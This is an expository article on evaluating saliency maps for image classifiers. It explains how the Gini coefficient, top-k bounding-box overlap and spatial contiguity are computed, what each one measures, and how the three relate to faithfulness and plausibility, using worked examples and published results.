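# Gini coefficient, top-k overlap with bounding boxes, and spatial contiguity as measures of saliency maps

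## Saliency maps and the three questions asked of them

A saliency map is a grid of numbers showing how important each part of an image is to one output of a machine-learning model. When an image classifier labels a photograph "dog", the saliency map for that label should have high numbers where the evidence for "dog" is and low numbers elsewhere. Researchers usually display the map as a coloured overlay on the photograph. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) write that such maps can be used to debug a model and find hidden biases in its data, but add that some critics think the benefit is overstated.

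An attribution method is a procedure that produces a saliency map. There are many, and two of them can give quite different maps for the same model and photograph, so researchers need a way to choose. Often they just judge the maps by eye. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 conference papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced methods for explaining a model, including but not limited to saliency maps. They found that 33% of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that look reasonable.

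Three simple numbers indicate whether the importance in a saliency map sits in few places, whether those places lie on the object, and whether they lie next to one another. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the map spreads importance over the cells of its grid. It is 0 when all cells are equal and almost 1 when a single cell holds all the importance. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scored cells that lie inside a bounding box, the rectangle that a person has drawn around the object. Spatial contiguity is the share of those k cells that touch at least one other cell in the top k. All three are quick to compute from the map without the model, though overlap also requires the bounding box.

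### How attribution methods fill the grid

The most direct approach uses the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed a little. One backward pass through the network gives the whole map. Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025) note in *Extremal Contours* that gradient-based maps often highlight many diffuse regions and are sensitive to noise. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input, often a black image, to the real one. The scores then sum to the difference between the model's outputs on the two images.

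Class activation maps come from deeper in the network. Grad-CAM, the most widely used of them, starts from the output of a late convolutional layer. This output is a coarse grid of positions with several hundred channels that respond to different visual patterns. Grad-CAM weights each channel by the gradient of the class score, averaged over all positions in that channel. It then sums the weighted channels, sets negative results to zero, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and rescales the values to between 0 and 1.

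Relevance propagation starts with the class score and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. Its rules are meant to conserve the total. Occlusion covers each part of the image in turn and records how far the class score falls, so it doesn't need access to the network's internals. RISE, a related method, uses many random masks, and other perturbation methods search for the mask that best preserves or destroys the prediction.

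Such a search tends to produce fragmented masks, so Karimzadeh and colleagues restrict theirs to a smooth closed contour. In its basic form, their method produces one connected region for any image and any model. Its high contiguity score therefore results from the restriction and is not evidence of what the model used.

The families also differ in whether their maps are signed. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) scores every patch of a video clip and shows evidence for the class in red and evidence against it in blue, whereas Grad-CAM discards negative values. Signs affect how a map is scored. Karimzadeh and colleagues take the Gini coefficient of absolute values, as does *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025), so a cell at −10 counts as much as a cell at +10. If a researcher then ranks the same cells by signed value to find the top k, the cell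 at −10 comes last. Both conventions are defensible, but a comparison between methods has to choose one and report it.

Saliency methods also differ in their native grid, the resolution at which they produce a map before any enlargement. A gradient map of a 224×224 image has 50,176 cells. Grad-CAM on a standard ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has 49 for the same image, because the last convolutional layers work on a 7×7 grid. Enlarging the smaller map to the size of the larger one adds no detail. *Respect the model* (2024) makes a small correction for this in the pointing game, which tests whether the single highest-scored point falls on the target. It expands the target region by 15 pixels to make the comparison between low-resolution and high-resolution maps fairer.

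### The same numbers in four arrangements

A small grid is enough to show that the three scores measure different qualities, though people often report them side by side as if they measured the same one.

In this example, an 8×8 map has a bounding box over its middle 4×4 cells. Four cells have the value 10 and the other sixty have the value 1, so the map sums to 100. The top-k set contains the k highest-scoring cells, so with k = 4 it contains exactly the four tens. The top-k fraction is k divided by the number of cells, here 4/64, or about 6%. We can now move the four tens around without changing anything else.

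| Where the four high cells lie | Gini coefficient | Top-4 overlap | Contiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2×2 block at the centre of the box | 0.34 | 1 | 1 |
| The four corners of the box | 0.34 | 1 | 0 |
| A 2×2 block in one corner of the grid | 0.34 | 0 | 1 |
| The four corners of the grid | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |

The maps cover every combination of extreme values for overlap and contiguity, but all have the same Gini coefficient. The sixty low cells make up 60/64 of the grid, or 93.75%, but hold only 60/100 of the importance. When a map contains just two different values, the Gini coefficient equals the difference between those shares, which here is 0.9375 − 0.60 = 0.3375. The calculation doesn't use the cells' positions, so shuffling all 64 cells at random would leave the coefficient unchanged.

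The Gini coefficient can also change while overlap and contiguity stay the same. If the four high cells stay where they are but their value rises from 10 to 100, the sixty low cells hold 60/460 of the total and the Gini coefficient rises to 0.81. If the high cells have a value of 2 instead of 10, it drops to 0.06. Neither change affects overlap or contiguity, because they depend only on which cells rank highest, not by how much.

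Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, did much the same thing to a real map. They multiplied its values by a coefficient and applied a softmax, a function that can stretch the differences between values while keeping their order. Larger coefficients focused the map more sharply without changing the ranking of its cells. Their point concerned two faithfulness tests that use only the ranking, but it also applies to overlap and contiguity, which can be identical for two maps that a viewer could easily tell apart.

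The results of Karimzadeh and colleagues give some reason to doubt that concentrated maps usually land on the object in practice. They compared five methods on 100 photographs from COCO, a dataset with annotated objects, using an image model named DINO, and set k equal to the size of the annotated region. Integrated Gradients had the lowest Gini coefficient of the five, at 0.561, but tied for the highest overlap, at 0.492. Smooth Mask, one of the methods that search for a mask, had the highest Gini coefficient, at 0.910, with an overlap of 0.454. (The paper's text credits the contour method with the best overlap on COCO throughout, but its figure for DINO is 0.481.) A gap of 0.04 on 100 photographs is weak evidence for ranking the methods, but the figures are evidence against assuming that a map with a high Gini coefficient is also on the object.

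### Faithfulness and plausibility

Whether a map is a good explanation depends on what one wants from it. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the model used to produce its output, and plausibility is how well the map agrees with what people expect the model to use.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping faithfulness and plausibility separate. They wrote about language models, but the argument does not depend on the kind of input. In their example, a judge receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. In their view, an explanation that convinces the judge without reflecting the model's reasoning may be the worst case, since the judge acts on it, with legal consequences. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as the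 property of being convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with this system than without it, because they learn that a sensible-looking explanation means a correct answer. The highlighted words still have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, so a measured benefit to users is not evidence of faithfulness.

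Measuring faithfulness requires intervening on the model or its input. Arrighi and colleagues, for instance, delete pixels from the most important downwards and track the class score. None of the three scores involves an intervention, so none measures faithfulness. Overlap comes closest to measuring plausibility, since the bounding box is a human label. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human labels to test faithfulness, because labels bring in people's views of what the model should do, and an explanation ought to work for the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

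Researchers who use overlap therefore need an extra assumption. Arrighi and colleagues explicitly assume that a classifier should concentrate mainly on the object and not on the background. This will often be roughly true, but Nauta and colleagues recall a well-known exception, a classifier that separates huskies from wolves by the snow behind them. A faithful map for this classifier highlights the snow and scores low on any comparison with the animal's outline. In the 8×8 grid it could look like the 2×2 block in the corner, with contiguity 1 and overlap 0, and the zero would reflect a fault in the classifier, not in the map.

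A map can also score well without showing anything about the model. The 2×2 block at the centre of the box scores 1 on both overlap and contiguity, but anyone could paint that block in the middle of every photograph without running a model. A map made without using the model or the image is called a control map. Trędowicz and colleagues include two in their comparisons, one that always favours the centre and one that is random. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, so the centred map can be hard to outscore.

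Even as a measure of plausibility, overlap is fairly crude. A map that highlights a dog's ears and muzzle and one that highlights a patch of its back can both have an overlap of 1, though most people would find the ears and muzzle a far more convincing reason to say "dog". The bounding box also includes any background in its corners.

### Two meanings of "coherence"

Papers on saliency maps often praise a map as coherent, and the word has two meanings that the three scores pull apart.

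One meaning of coherence is tidiness, which is a property of the map alone. A catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes the expectation that relevant information in an image should lie in a "smooth and coherent region". Contiguity measures this kind of coherence, as do related metrics such as the area of the smallest rectangle that encloses the highlighted cells.

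The other meaning is agreement with prior knowledge. In the Co-12 framework, Nauta and colleagues' list of twelve properties of a good explanation, Coherence is the extent to which an explanation fits background knowledge, beliefs and general consensus, so it is another name for plausibility. They distinguish it from "internal" coherence, where the parts of an explanation fit together. Top-k overlap belongs under Coherence because their review uses the term "location coherence" for comparisons between a heatmap and object boxes, segmentation masks or records of where people looked. The framework lists faithfulness separately, as Correctness.

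In the table above, the 2×2 block in the corner of the grid is coherent only if the word means tidy, and the four corners of the box are coherent only if it means plausible. A paper that reports "more coherent maps" without naming its measure could be claiming either.

The Gini coefficient fits neither meaning well. A tidy map in the DFKI sense has its important cells in one small, connected region, and the Gini coefficient reflects at most how small that region is. In the Co-12 list it falls under Compactness, which concerns the size of an explanation and is based on the limits of what people can take in at once. Arrighi and colleagues make the same division under slightly different names, placing the Gini-based measure under complexity and agreement with segmentation masks under coherence.

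Contiguity does not clearly match any of the twelve Co-12 properties. The closest idea in the review is spatial autocorrelation, which measures how similar neighbouring cells are. One research group had used it as a training objective. Nauta and colleagues had not seen anyone evaluate explanations with it, though they thought it might suit heatmaps. The Co-12 property of Continuity is different from contiguity, and requires that the explanation change little when small changes to the input leave the model's response nearly the same.

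*EXCODER* (2026), a paper on classifying time series, measures coherence by how well different explanation methods agree. This is still the Co-12 meaning, since Nauta and colleagues allow established methods to be used as the ground truth when no annotation exists. But two methods can agree because they share a flaw, so a high score of this kind is weaker evidence than agreement with an independent annotation. The measure also uses no bounding box and does not test whether the important cells touch.

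## How the Gini coefficient measures concentration

The Gini coefficient comes from economics, where it measures how unequally a population shares its wealth. In a saliency map, it measures how unequally importance is distributed across the cells.

### From a map to a number

The usual computation begins with the absolute value of every cell. The d cells then go in order from smallest to largest. If v(k) is the k-th smallest value and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of all the values, the coefficient is

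G = 1 − 2 × Σ [v(k) / ‖v‖₁] × [(d − k + 0.5) / d], summed over k = 1 to d.

The first bracket is a cell's share of the total importance. The second is a weight that falls from almost 1 for the least important cell to almost 0 for the most important, so importance in the low-ranked cells lowers the score most. The Gini coefficient is undefined for a map of only zeros, because its total importance is zero.

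Suppose a map has four cells, with scores −3, 0, 1 and 4. The sorted absolute values are 0, 1, 3 and 4, their total is 8, and the weights are 7/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The weighted shares add up to 18/64, or 0.28, which gives G = 1 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.44.

The Gini coefficient can also be read from the Lorenz curve, which plots the cumulative share of importance against the cumulative share of cells, with the cells sorted from least to most important. The curve is a straight diagonal if all cells are equally important, and otherwise it sags below the diagonal. The coefficient is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, draw the curve for the values 1, 1, 2, 3 and 10. The four smallest make up 80% of the values but only 41% of the total, and the coefficient is 0.47.

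As a reference for reading published scores, a uniform map scores 0. A map with one non-zero cell scores 1 − 1/d, which is 0.98 on Grad-CAM's 49 cells and 0.99998 on the 50,176 pixels of a 224×224 image. A flat mask that covers a fraction s of the image, with zeros elsewhere, scores 1 − s, so a mask over 5% of the image scores 0.95.

A saliency map of pure noise has a Gini coefficient well above 0. If every cell is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the absolute values have a coefficient of √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Noise from a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values more often, has a coefficient of 0.5, so a map with that coefficient may have no structure.

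### Why Hurley and Rickard preferred it

Many formulas measure concentration, or "sparsity" as signal-processing researchers call it. Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen of them against six criteria, four of which go back to the economist Hugh Dalton's work on inequality. Applied to a saliency map, the criteria are:

- **Transfer:** moving importance from a higher cell to a lower one, without reversing their order, lowers the score.
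- **Scaling:** multiplying every cell by the same positive number changes nothing.
- **Added constant:** adding the same positive amount to every cell lowers the score, unless all cells were equal to begin with.
- **Cloning:** replacing every cell by the same number of copies changes nothing.
- **One dominant cell:** once a cell is large enough, making it larger still raises the score.
- **Empty cells:** adding cells with a value of zero raises the score.

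(One table in the paper prints the inequality for the added constant the wrong way round. The definition has it right.)

Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure with the transfer and scaling properties also has the dominant-cell property, and that any measure with those two properties and cloning also has the empty-cell property. This leaves four requirements, and only the Gini coefficient, of the fifteen measures, meets them all. The Hoyer measure, which compares the sum of the values with the square root of the sum of their squares, fails only on cloning. They concede that cloning is debatable for some applications, and that both measures meet every requirement when the number of cells is fixed. For maps on the same grid, their argument is therefore no reason to prefer Gini over Hoyer.

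None of the six criteria concerns where the importance lies, either. In fact, before listing the criteria, Hurley and Rickard require that a measure not depend on the order of the values. This is sensible for a general list of coefficients, which may have no meaningful layout. It is also why the four arrangements of the 8×8 example in the previous section all scored 0.34.

The empty-cell property can be written as a formula. If a fraction p of the cells have a coefficient of G among themselves and the rest are zero, the whole map has a coefficient of 1 − p × (1 − G). Surrounding the 8×8 example with 64 empty cells would therefore raise its coefficient from 0.34 to 0.67 without changing the original cells.

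### Shifting, rectifying and rescaling

Researchers almost always rescale the output of an attribution method before scoring it, often for display. Some kinds of rescaling change the Gini coefficient by more than the effects researchers want to measure.

Dividing a saliency map by its maximum or total doesn't change its Gini coefficient G, because of the scaling property, but subtracting its minimum can. G is equivalently the average absolute difference between two cells, divided by twice the mean. Adding a constant c to every cell leaves the differences unchanged and adds c to the mean, so G is multiplied by mean/(mean + c), provided that no value is negative before or after.

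In the 8×8 example, the mean is 100/64, or 1.56. Subtracting the minimum of 1 lowers the mean to 0.56 and raises the coefficient from 0.34 to 0.94, because the sixty low cells are now zero and only the four high cells have any value. A paper could describe either version as "normalised to between 0 and 1", one after division by the maximum and the other after min-max scaling, which subtracts the minimum first. The two maps would look different on screen, but a reader who sees only the score can't tell which scaling was used.

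The Gini coefficient of a signed map also depends on how negative values are handled. The table gives the coefficient under three treatments for the four-cell map above and for Gaussian noise on a 224×224 grid.

| Treatment of signed scores | Map with −3, 0, 1, 4 | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Negative values set to zero | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Min-max scaling | 0.39 | about 0.13 |

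Setting negative values to zero usually raises the coefficient because it creates more cells with a value of zero. In the noise, half of the cells become zero, and the formula gives 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.41) = 0.71. It can also lower the coefficient. If the scores are −10, 1, 1 and 1, it removes the one cell that stood out, and the coefficient falls from 0.52 to 0.25. Min-max scaling lowers the coefficient of noise because the most negative cell becomes 0 and a cell with no importance moves to near the middle of the range.

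With absolute values, the Gini coefficient measures how concentrated the influence on the score is, whatever its direction, while keeping only positive values measures how concentrated the evidence for the class is. I see no general reason to prefer one over the other, but min-max scaling of a signed map measures neither. Some methods include this choice in their definition. Grad-CAM, for example, sets negative values to zero, so comparing it with the absolute values of Integrated Gradients gives Grad-CAM an advantage unrelated to how well either method finds the important regions.

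### Adversarial training and pruning

In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2020, first circulated in 2018), Chalasani, Chen and colleagues applied the Gini coefficient to attributions in the form that later work copies. They wanted to know whether adversarial training makes a model's saliency maps more concentrated. Before training on each example, adversarial training makes the small change to it that most increases the model's error, moving no input value by more than a limit ε.

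The mathematics of single-layer models, such as logistic regression, shows why adversarial training should concentrate attributions on fewer inputs. The worst possible change moves every input value by ε in the harmful direction, which changes the model's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training against this change therefore pulls weights towards zero. On average, the weights of a group of inputs shrink when their association with the correct label is weaker than ε. In a single-layer model, Integrated Gradients scores each input in proportion to its weight times its distance from the reference input, so an input with a weight near zero gets an attribution near zero.

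That proof doesn't cover deep networks, so Chalasani and colleagues tested those by experiment. They trained convolutional networks on three image datasets (MNIST's handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST's clothes and CIFAR-10's small colour photographs) and logistic regression models on two tabular datasets, Mushroom and Spambase. For each dataset, they compared an ordinary model with one trained adversarially and one trained with L1 regularisation, which directly penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values.

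On the images, adversarial training raised the average Gini coefficient by 0.06 to 0.08, and L1 regularisation raised it by at most 0.022. On the tabular data, adversarial training and L1 regularisation had similar effects. Both raised the coefficient by 0.06 on Mushroom, and they raised it by 0.17 and 0.15 respectively on Spambase. This roughly matches the theory for one-layer models, where both techniques shrink the same sum of weights. It is not known why adversarial training raises the coefficient so much more than L1 regularisation in deep networks. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and by 4.7 points on Fashion-MNIST.

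Chalasani and colleagues reported gains instead of raw scores because, as they note, even an ordinary model can get a high coefficient on data like MNIST, where most of each image is black. With a black reference image, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero regardless of the network, and by the empty-cell formula these zeros raise the coefficient.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) repeated the comparison and added a third kind of model, which combines adversarial training with a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps. They averaged the Gini coefficient over 1,000 test images that all three models classified correctly. ImageNette is a set of larger photographs in ten easy classes.

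| Method and dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Plain gradient, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Plain gradient, ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Integrated Gradients, Fashion-MNIST | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, ImageNette | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

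Adversarial training raised the coefficient in every row, by 0.02 to 0.20. The gains were smallest on ImageNette. Image size may be the reason, but Bhusal and colleagues also used a limit ε there that was about 25 times smaller than on the other two datasets, so the two explanations can't be separated. Accuracy on unaltered images fell more than in the earlier paper, by about 10 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and by more than 25 on ImageNette.

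In the left-hand column, plain gradients of ordinary models score between 0.49 and 0.54, about the same as the reference value for Laplace noise, so one cannot tell from the coefficient alone whether these maps contain any information. Integrated Gradients scores higher, by 0.12 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette and by 0.23 on Fashion-MNIST. The black backgrounds of the Fashion-MNIST pictures probably account for much of the extra gap.

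Pruning, which removes some of a network's weights to make it smaller, has given less consistent results. Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller is Better*, expected pruning to concentrate the saliency maps of traffic-sign classifiers. They removed 10% to 20% of the weights, either before or after training, and tested three gradient-based methods on American and German signs. Pruning after training changed the average coefficient by no more than 0.01. Pruning before training left the average unchanged or lowered it, by as much as 0.25 in one case. Adversarial training had raised the coefficient in all of the experiments above, but here it lowered the coefficient by 0.03 to 0.05 on the American signs and raised it by 0.01 to 0.03 on the German ones.

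Suwal and colleagues nevertheless found the pruned models' maps clearer by eye, with sharper outlines of the pedestrian on a warning sign, and concluded that the Gini coefficient doesn't fully capture the improvement. They could well be right, since rearranging a map's values can make it tidier without changing the coefficient. But that leaves only a handful of pictures as evidence for the improvement. They also still claim in their list of contributions that pruning makes the maps sparser, which contradicts the results in their tables.

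The outcome was different on ImageNette. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* describes a network pruned in stages, until up to 70% of its weights were removed, and retrained after each stage. The coefficient rose with light pruning, peaking at about 10% for plain gradients and about 20% for Integrated Gradients, while accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of the original. The paper plots the coefficients but doesn't list their values. The main text says the gains level off with heavier pruning, but the abstract and appendix say concentration falls.

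So neither technique reliably raises the coefficient across datasets. Bhusal and Rastogi co-authored all the 2025 and 2026 papers discussed here, so the recent evidence comes largely from a single research group. They use the same formula throughout, which makes the numbers easier to compare.

### When a setting fixes the score

The 1 − s rule for flat masks explains some scores that at first seem to be new findings. In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) introduced an attribution method that looks for groups of input values that jointly affect the output, and used the Gini coefficient to rank it against five other methods. Across four networks and two datasets, H-Sets scored 0.89 to 0.98 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.57 to 0.81.

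But H-Sets selects a limited number of groups, five by default, and the user sets the maximum size of each. Everything outside the groups is zero. If the images have the usual 224×224 pixels with three colour values each, the user's setting determines the largest share of the input that can be non-zero, which gives 1 − s. The table compares this prediction with Mehrotra and colleagues' measurements on one network. Its last column is their faithfulness score, which is higher when removing the most important pixels lowers the model's accuracy more.

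| Maximum group size | Predicted 1 − s | Measured Gini | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 5,000 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.37 |

The prediction is never off by more than 0.02, even though it uses no information about the images or the network. The assumption about colour values is mine, but the close fit suggests it is right. A high coefficient for H-Sets therefore mostly reflects how many input values the user allowed it to highlight. The same applies to any method that returns a mask of a chosen size.

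The coefficient also depends on the network, even for a method without such a setting. In the same comparison, Integrated Gradients scored 0.60 on one ImageNet classifier and 0.81 on another, a larger difference than most of the gains from adversarial training.

### Other measures of concentration

Three alternatives are about as easy to compute. The first is entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is each cell's share of the total importance. The "effective number" of cells, e^H, is the number of equally important cells that would have the same entropy. Dividing it by d gives an effective share of the map, which is small when the map is concentrated. The second alternative is the maximum divided by the mean. The third, and the simplest to explain, is the smallest share of cells that together hold half of the total importance.

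All of them agree about flat masks, where a smaller mask always counts as more concentrated. They come apart on less tidy maps.

| Map | Gini | Effective share | Maximum / mean | Share holding half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 8×8 example | 0.34 | 62% | 6.4 | 22% |
| Half of the importance spread evenly over 10% of cells, half over the rest | 0.40 | 60% | 5 | 10% |
| All of the importance spread evenly over 20% of cells | 0.80 | 20% | 5 | 10% |
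| 10,000 cells with the value 1, except for one with the value 1,000 | 0.09 | 59% | 909 | 45% |

The two middle maps have the same maximum over mean, and the same share of cells holds half of their importance, but the Gini coefficient of one is twice that of the other. The maps differ only in their backgrounds. One has a faint background that covers everything, while most of the other's background is zero. The Gini coefficient and the effective share both reflect this difference because they use every cell. The other two measures depend mainly on the highest-ranked cells.

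Which behaviour is better depends on what a researcher wants to know. For a map that will be shown to people, the share of pixels holding half the total saliency is closer to what they see, because a faint haze may hardly be visible. A researcher checking whether the method assigns importance to irrelevant pixels needs a measure that responds to the haze. The ratio of maximum to mean is the hardest to defend, because a single extreme pixel can raise it to 909 in an otherwise uniform map.

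Hurley and Rickard found that two measures based on Shannon entropy failed all six of their criteria, but one of the formulas uses squared values and the other doesn't convert the values to shares. Their results don't rule out entropy, because the effective share as defined here satisfies all six criteria once it is subtracted from 1 so that higher means more concentrated. The Gini coefficient did best of the fifteen measures they tested, but it isn't the only measure with those properties. Its main practical advantage today is probably that other papers report it.

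### Are concentrated maps easier to understand?

Most papers that report the Gini coefficient treat a high value as a sign that people will find the map easier to understand. There is little evidence for this, though it is plausible up to a point, because a map that highlights everything doesn't help anyone.

Chalasani and colleagues call sparse attributions highly desirable for a "human-friendly" explanation, citing a textbook. Their example is a loan decision, which customers and regulators want explained in simple terms, but the experiments they describe measure only concentration and accuracy. The two pruning papers repeat the claim that sparser explanations are more comprehensible and human-friendly, and they report no user studies either. Mehrotra and colleagues go a little further and describe the coefficient as a way to assess comprehensibility.

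Bhusal and colleagues recruited 65 graduate students with at least a year of computer vision experience. They showed the students plain-gradient maps from each of their three models for ten Fashion-MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images, without saying which model was which. The students rated on a five-point scale whether each map gave enough information to understand the model's decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

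The average ratings for sufficient information were 2.08 for the ordinary model, 2.99 for the adversarial one and 3.33 for the adversarial one with blurring. The improvement from the ordinary model to the adversarial one fits the claim well, since the Gini coefficient also rose by about 0.2 on both datasets. The further improvement with blurring does not fit, because the coefficient was 0.01 lower. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% chose the blurred model's map as the most comprehensible and 27% chose the adversarial one's.

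Their comments suggest why. Some described the adversarial maps as sharper but incomplete, missing structure around the object, and praised the blurred model's maps for matching the object better. The Gini coefficient doesn't measure where the importance lies or how connected the important regions are. Trust hardly differed between the two models, at 3.08 and 3.14.

Even the improvement from 2.08 to 2.99 is hard to attribute to concentration itself, because adversarial training changes which pixels a map highlights as well as how many. The students also rated their satisfaction with an explanation, which doesn't show whether they understood the model any better. One could test that by having them predict the model's outputs on new images. A better-controlled experiment would show people the same map at several levels of sharpness, like those Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère produced with their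 softmax.

Researchers who report the coefficient don't always want it as high as possible. Mehrotra and colleagues criticise the maps of a rival method, MoXI, as extremely compact but often too localised to give the necessary context. In their test of their own method, a maximum group size of 250 gave the highest Gini coefficient and faithfulness score and required less computation, but they set the default to 2,000 because the maps looked more coherent.

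## How top-k overlap with a bounding box measures localisation

Unlike the Gini coefficient, top-k overlap depends on where a map's important cells lie.

### Counting cells inside the box

The top-k overlap is h/k, where h is the number of cells among the k highest-scoring that lie inside the bounding box.

Each pixel needs a single score before it can be ranked, but a gradient map has three values per pixel, one for each colour channel. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) takes the largest absolute value of the three and reports that the mean does worse. The ranking also depends on whether the scores keep their sign. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022), Suh, Kim and colleagues tried raw and absolute values for each method and reported whichever scored better. This shows each method at its better setting, but it means that the methods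 in their table don't all follow the same convention.

Ties can also change the result. In the earlier 8×8 map with the 2×2 block at the centre of the 4×4 box, raising k from 4 to 16 requires choosing twelve more cells from the sixty tied at 1. A program that chooses them in reading order takes cells from the top two rows, all outside the box, and scores 4/16, or 0.25. One that chooses the other twelve cells of the box scores 1. Choosing at random is fairest and gives 0.40 on average. Ties are rare in gradient maps but common in maps with many zeros, including masks and Grad-CAM.

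### Precision, recall and intersection over union

Papers use names like "localisation score" for at least three different ratios. Dividing h by k gives precision, the share of selected cells that lie in the box. Dividing h by the number of cells in the box gives recall, the share of the box that the selection covers. Intersection over union (IoU) divides h by the number of cells that are in the selection, the box or both. The table shows all three for a box of 16 cells.

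| Selected cells | Of which in the box | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

No map could score higher in the top or bottom row, because four cells can cover at most a quarter of the box and 32 cells can't all fit inside it. A recall of 0.25 could therefore be the best possible result or a poor one, depending on k.

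In the middle row, k equals the number of cells in the box, so precision and recall have the same denominator and are equal. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) calls this version relevance rank accuracy. If the overlap is r and the selection and the box each have n cells, they share rn cells and together cover 2n − rn, so the IoU is r/(2 − r). An overlap of 0.5 gives an IoU of 0.33, and an overlap of 0.8 gives 0.67.

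Converting overlap to IoU never changes which of two maps scores higher on a single image, but it can change which of two methods has the higher average, because IoU rises faster at higher overlaps. For example, a method with an overlap of 0.50 on each of two images has an average IoU of 0.33. A method with overlaps of 0 and 0.98 has a lower average overlap, 0.49, but a higher average IoU, 0.48.

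Suh and colleagues provide a numerical check of the formula using heart recordings. Their target was the stretch of signal containing the abnormal beats, and they set k to its length. With random scores, the highest-scoring point fell inside the target 18.6% of the time, so the target covered about that share of the average recording. The formula turns 0.186 into an IoU of 0.102, and they measured 0.109. The measured value should be slightly higher because the targets varied in length, which raises the average IoU.

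### The pointing game

The pointing game, which uses only the highest-scored point, is roughly top-k overlap with k = 1. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* introduced it to test whether a map can pick out one category of object in a crowded scene. A map scores a hit if its highest-scored point falls on any annotated instance of the category. The annotations were bounding boxes for the PASCAL VOC dataset and segmentation masks, which trace an object's outline, for COCO.

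The pointing game corresponds only roughly to k = 1 because most versions add rules. *There and Back Again* (2020) accepts a maximum within 15 pixels of the annotation and averages the accuracy over classes so that common classes don't dominate. The tolerance matters most for small objects. On a 224×224 image, a 71×71 box covers 10% of the area, but the region that counts as a hit covers about 20%. The paper also reports results for a "difficult" subset, where a lucky hit is less likely because the annotated class covers less than 25% of the image and at least one other class is present.

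The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring cell. In the heart recordings, Integrated Gradients hit the target 68% of the time and Grad-CAM 70%, but their IoUs were 0.22 and 0.48. The highest-scoring cell was almost as reliable for Integrated Gradients as for Grad-CAM, but the other high scores from Integrated Gradients were much more scattered.

In some saliency maps, several pixels tie for the highest value. Quantus, a widely used software library for evaluating explanations, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies on the target. *Playing the network backward* (2026) points out that this favours maps made of flat patches, where hundreds or thousands of pixels can share the maximum. Drawing one of the tied pixels at random instead removed most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole patches of an image at once. Ties are a bigger problem for *Understanding Deep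 Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), because its masks contain only zeros and ones. To get a single maximum, it adds up masks of four sizes and blurs the sum, so its pointing-game score partly reflects the blurring.

Each image also contributes only a hit or a miss, which makes the spread of the scores easy to misread. Arrighi and colleagues report pointing-game scores such as 0.85 ± 0.36 and 0.67 ± 0.47 for networks trained in different ways, and conclude that the results are too noisy to rank the networks. They describe the ± values as the spread over five training runs. But hits and misses that average 0.85 always have a standard deviation of 0.36, and those that average 0.67 have one of 0.47. The ± values are therefore almost certainly the spread over images, which doesn't measure how precisely the average is known. With 1,000 images, the standard error of the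 average would be between 0.01 and 0.02, and a gap of 0.18 would be far too large to result from the choice of images. Differences between training runs could still matter, but the published figures don't show how large they are.

### What a random map would score

If a box covers a share b of the image, a random map will on average put a share b of its top k cells inside it, whatever k is. The chance level of the precision form is therefore b, and the score can be rescaled so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect result stays at 1:

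corrected overlap = (p − b) / (1 − b),

where p is the measured overlap. With a box over 10% of the image, an overlap of 0.64 has a corrected value of 0.60. With a box over 60% of the image, the same overlap has a corrected value of only 0.10. In fact, if k equals the area of the larger box, no map can score below 0.33. The selection then covers 60% of the image, only 40% of the image is outside the box, and the rest of the selection has to be inside.

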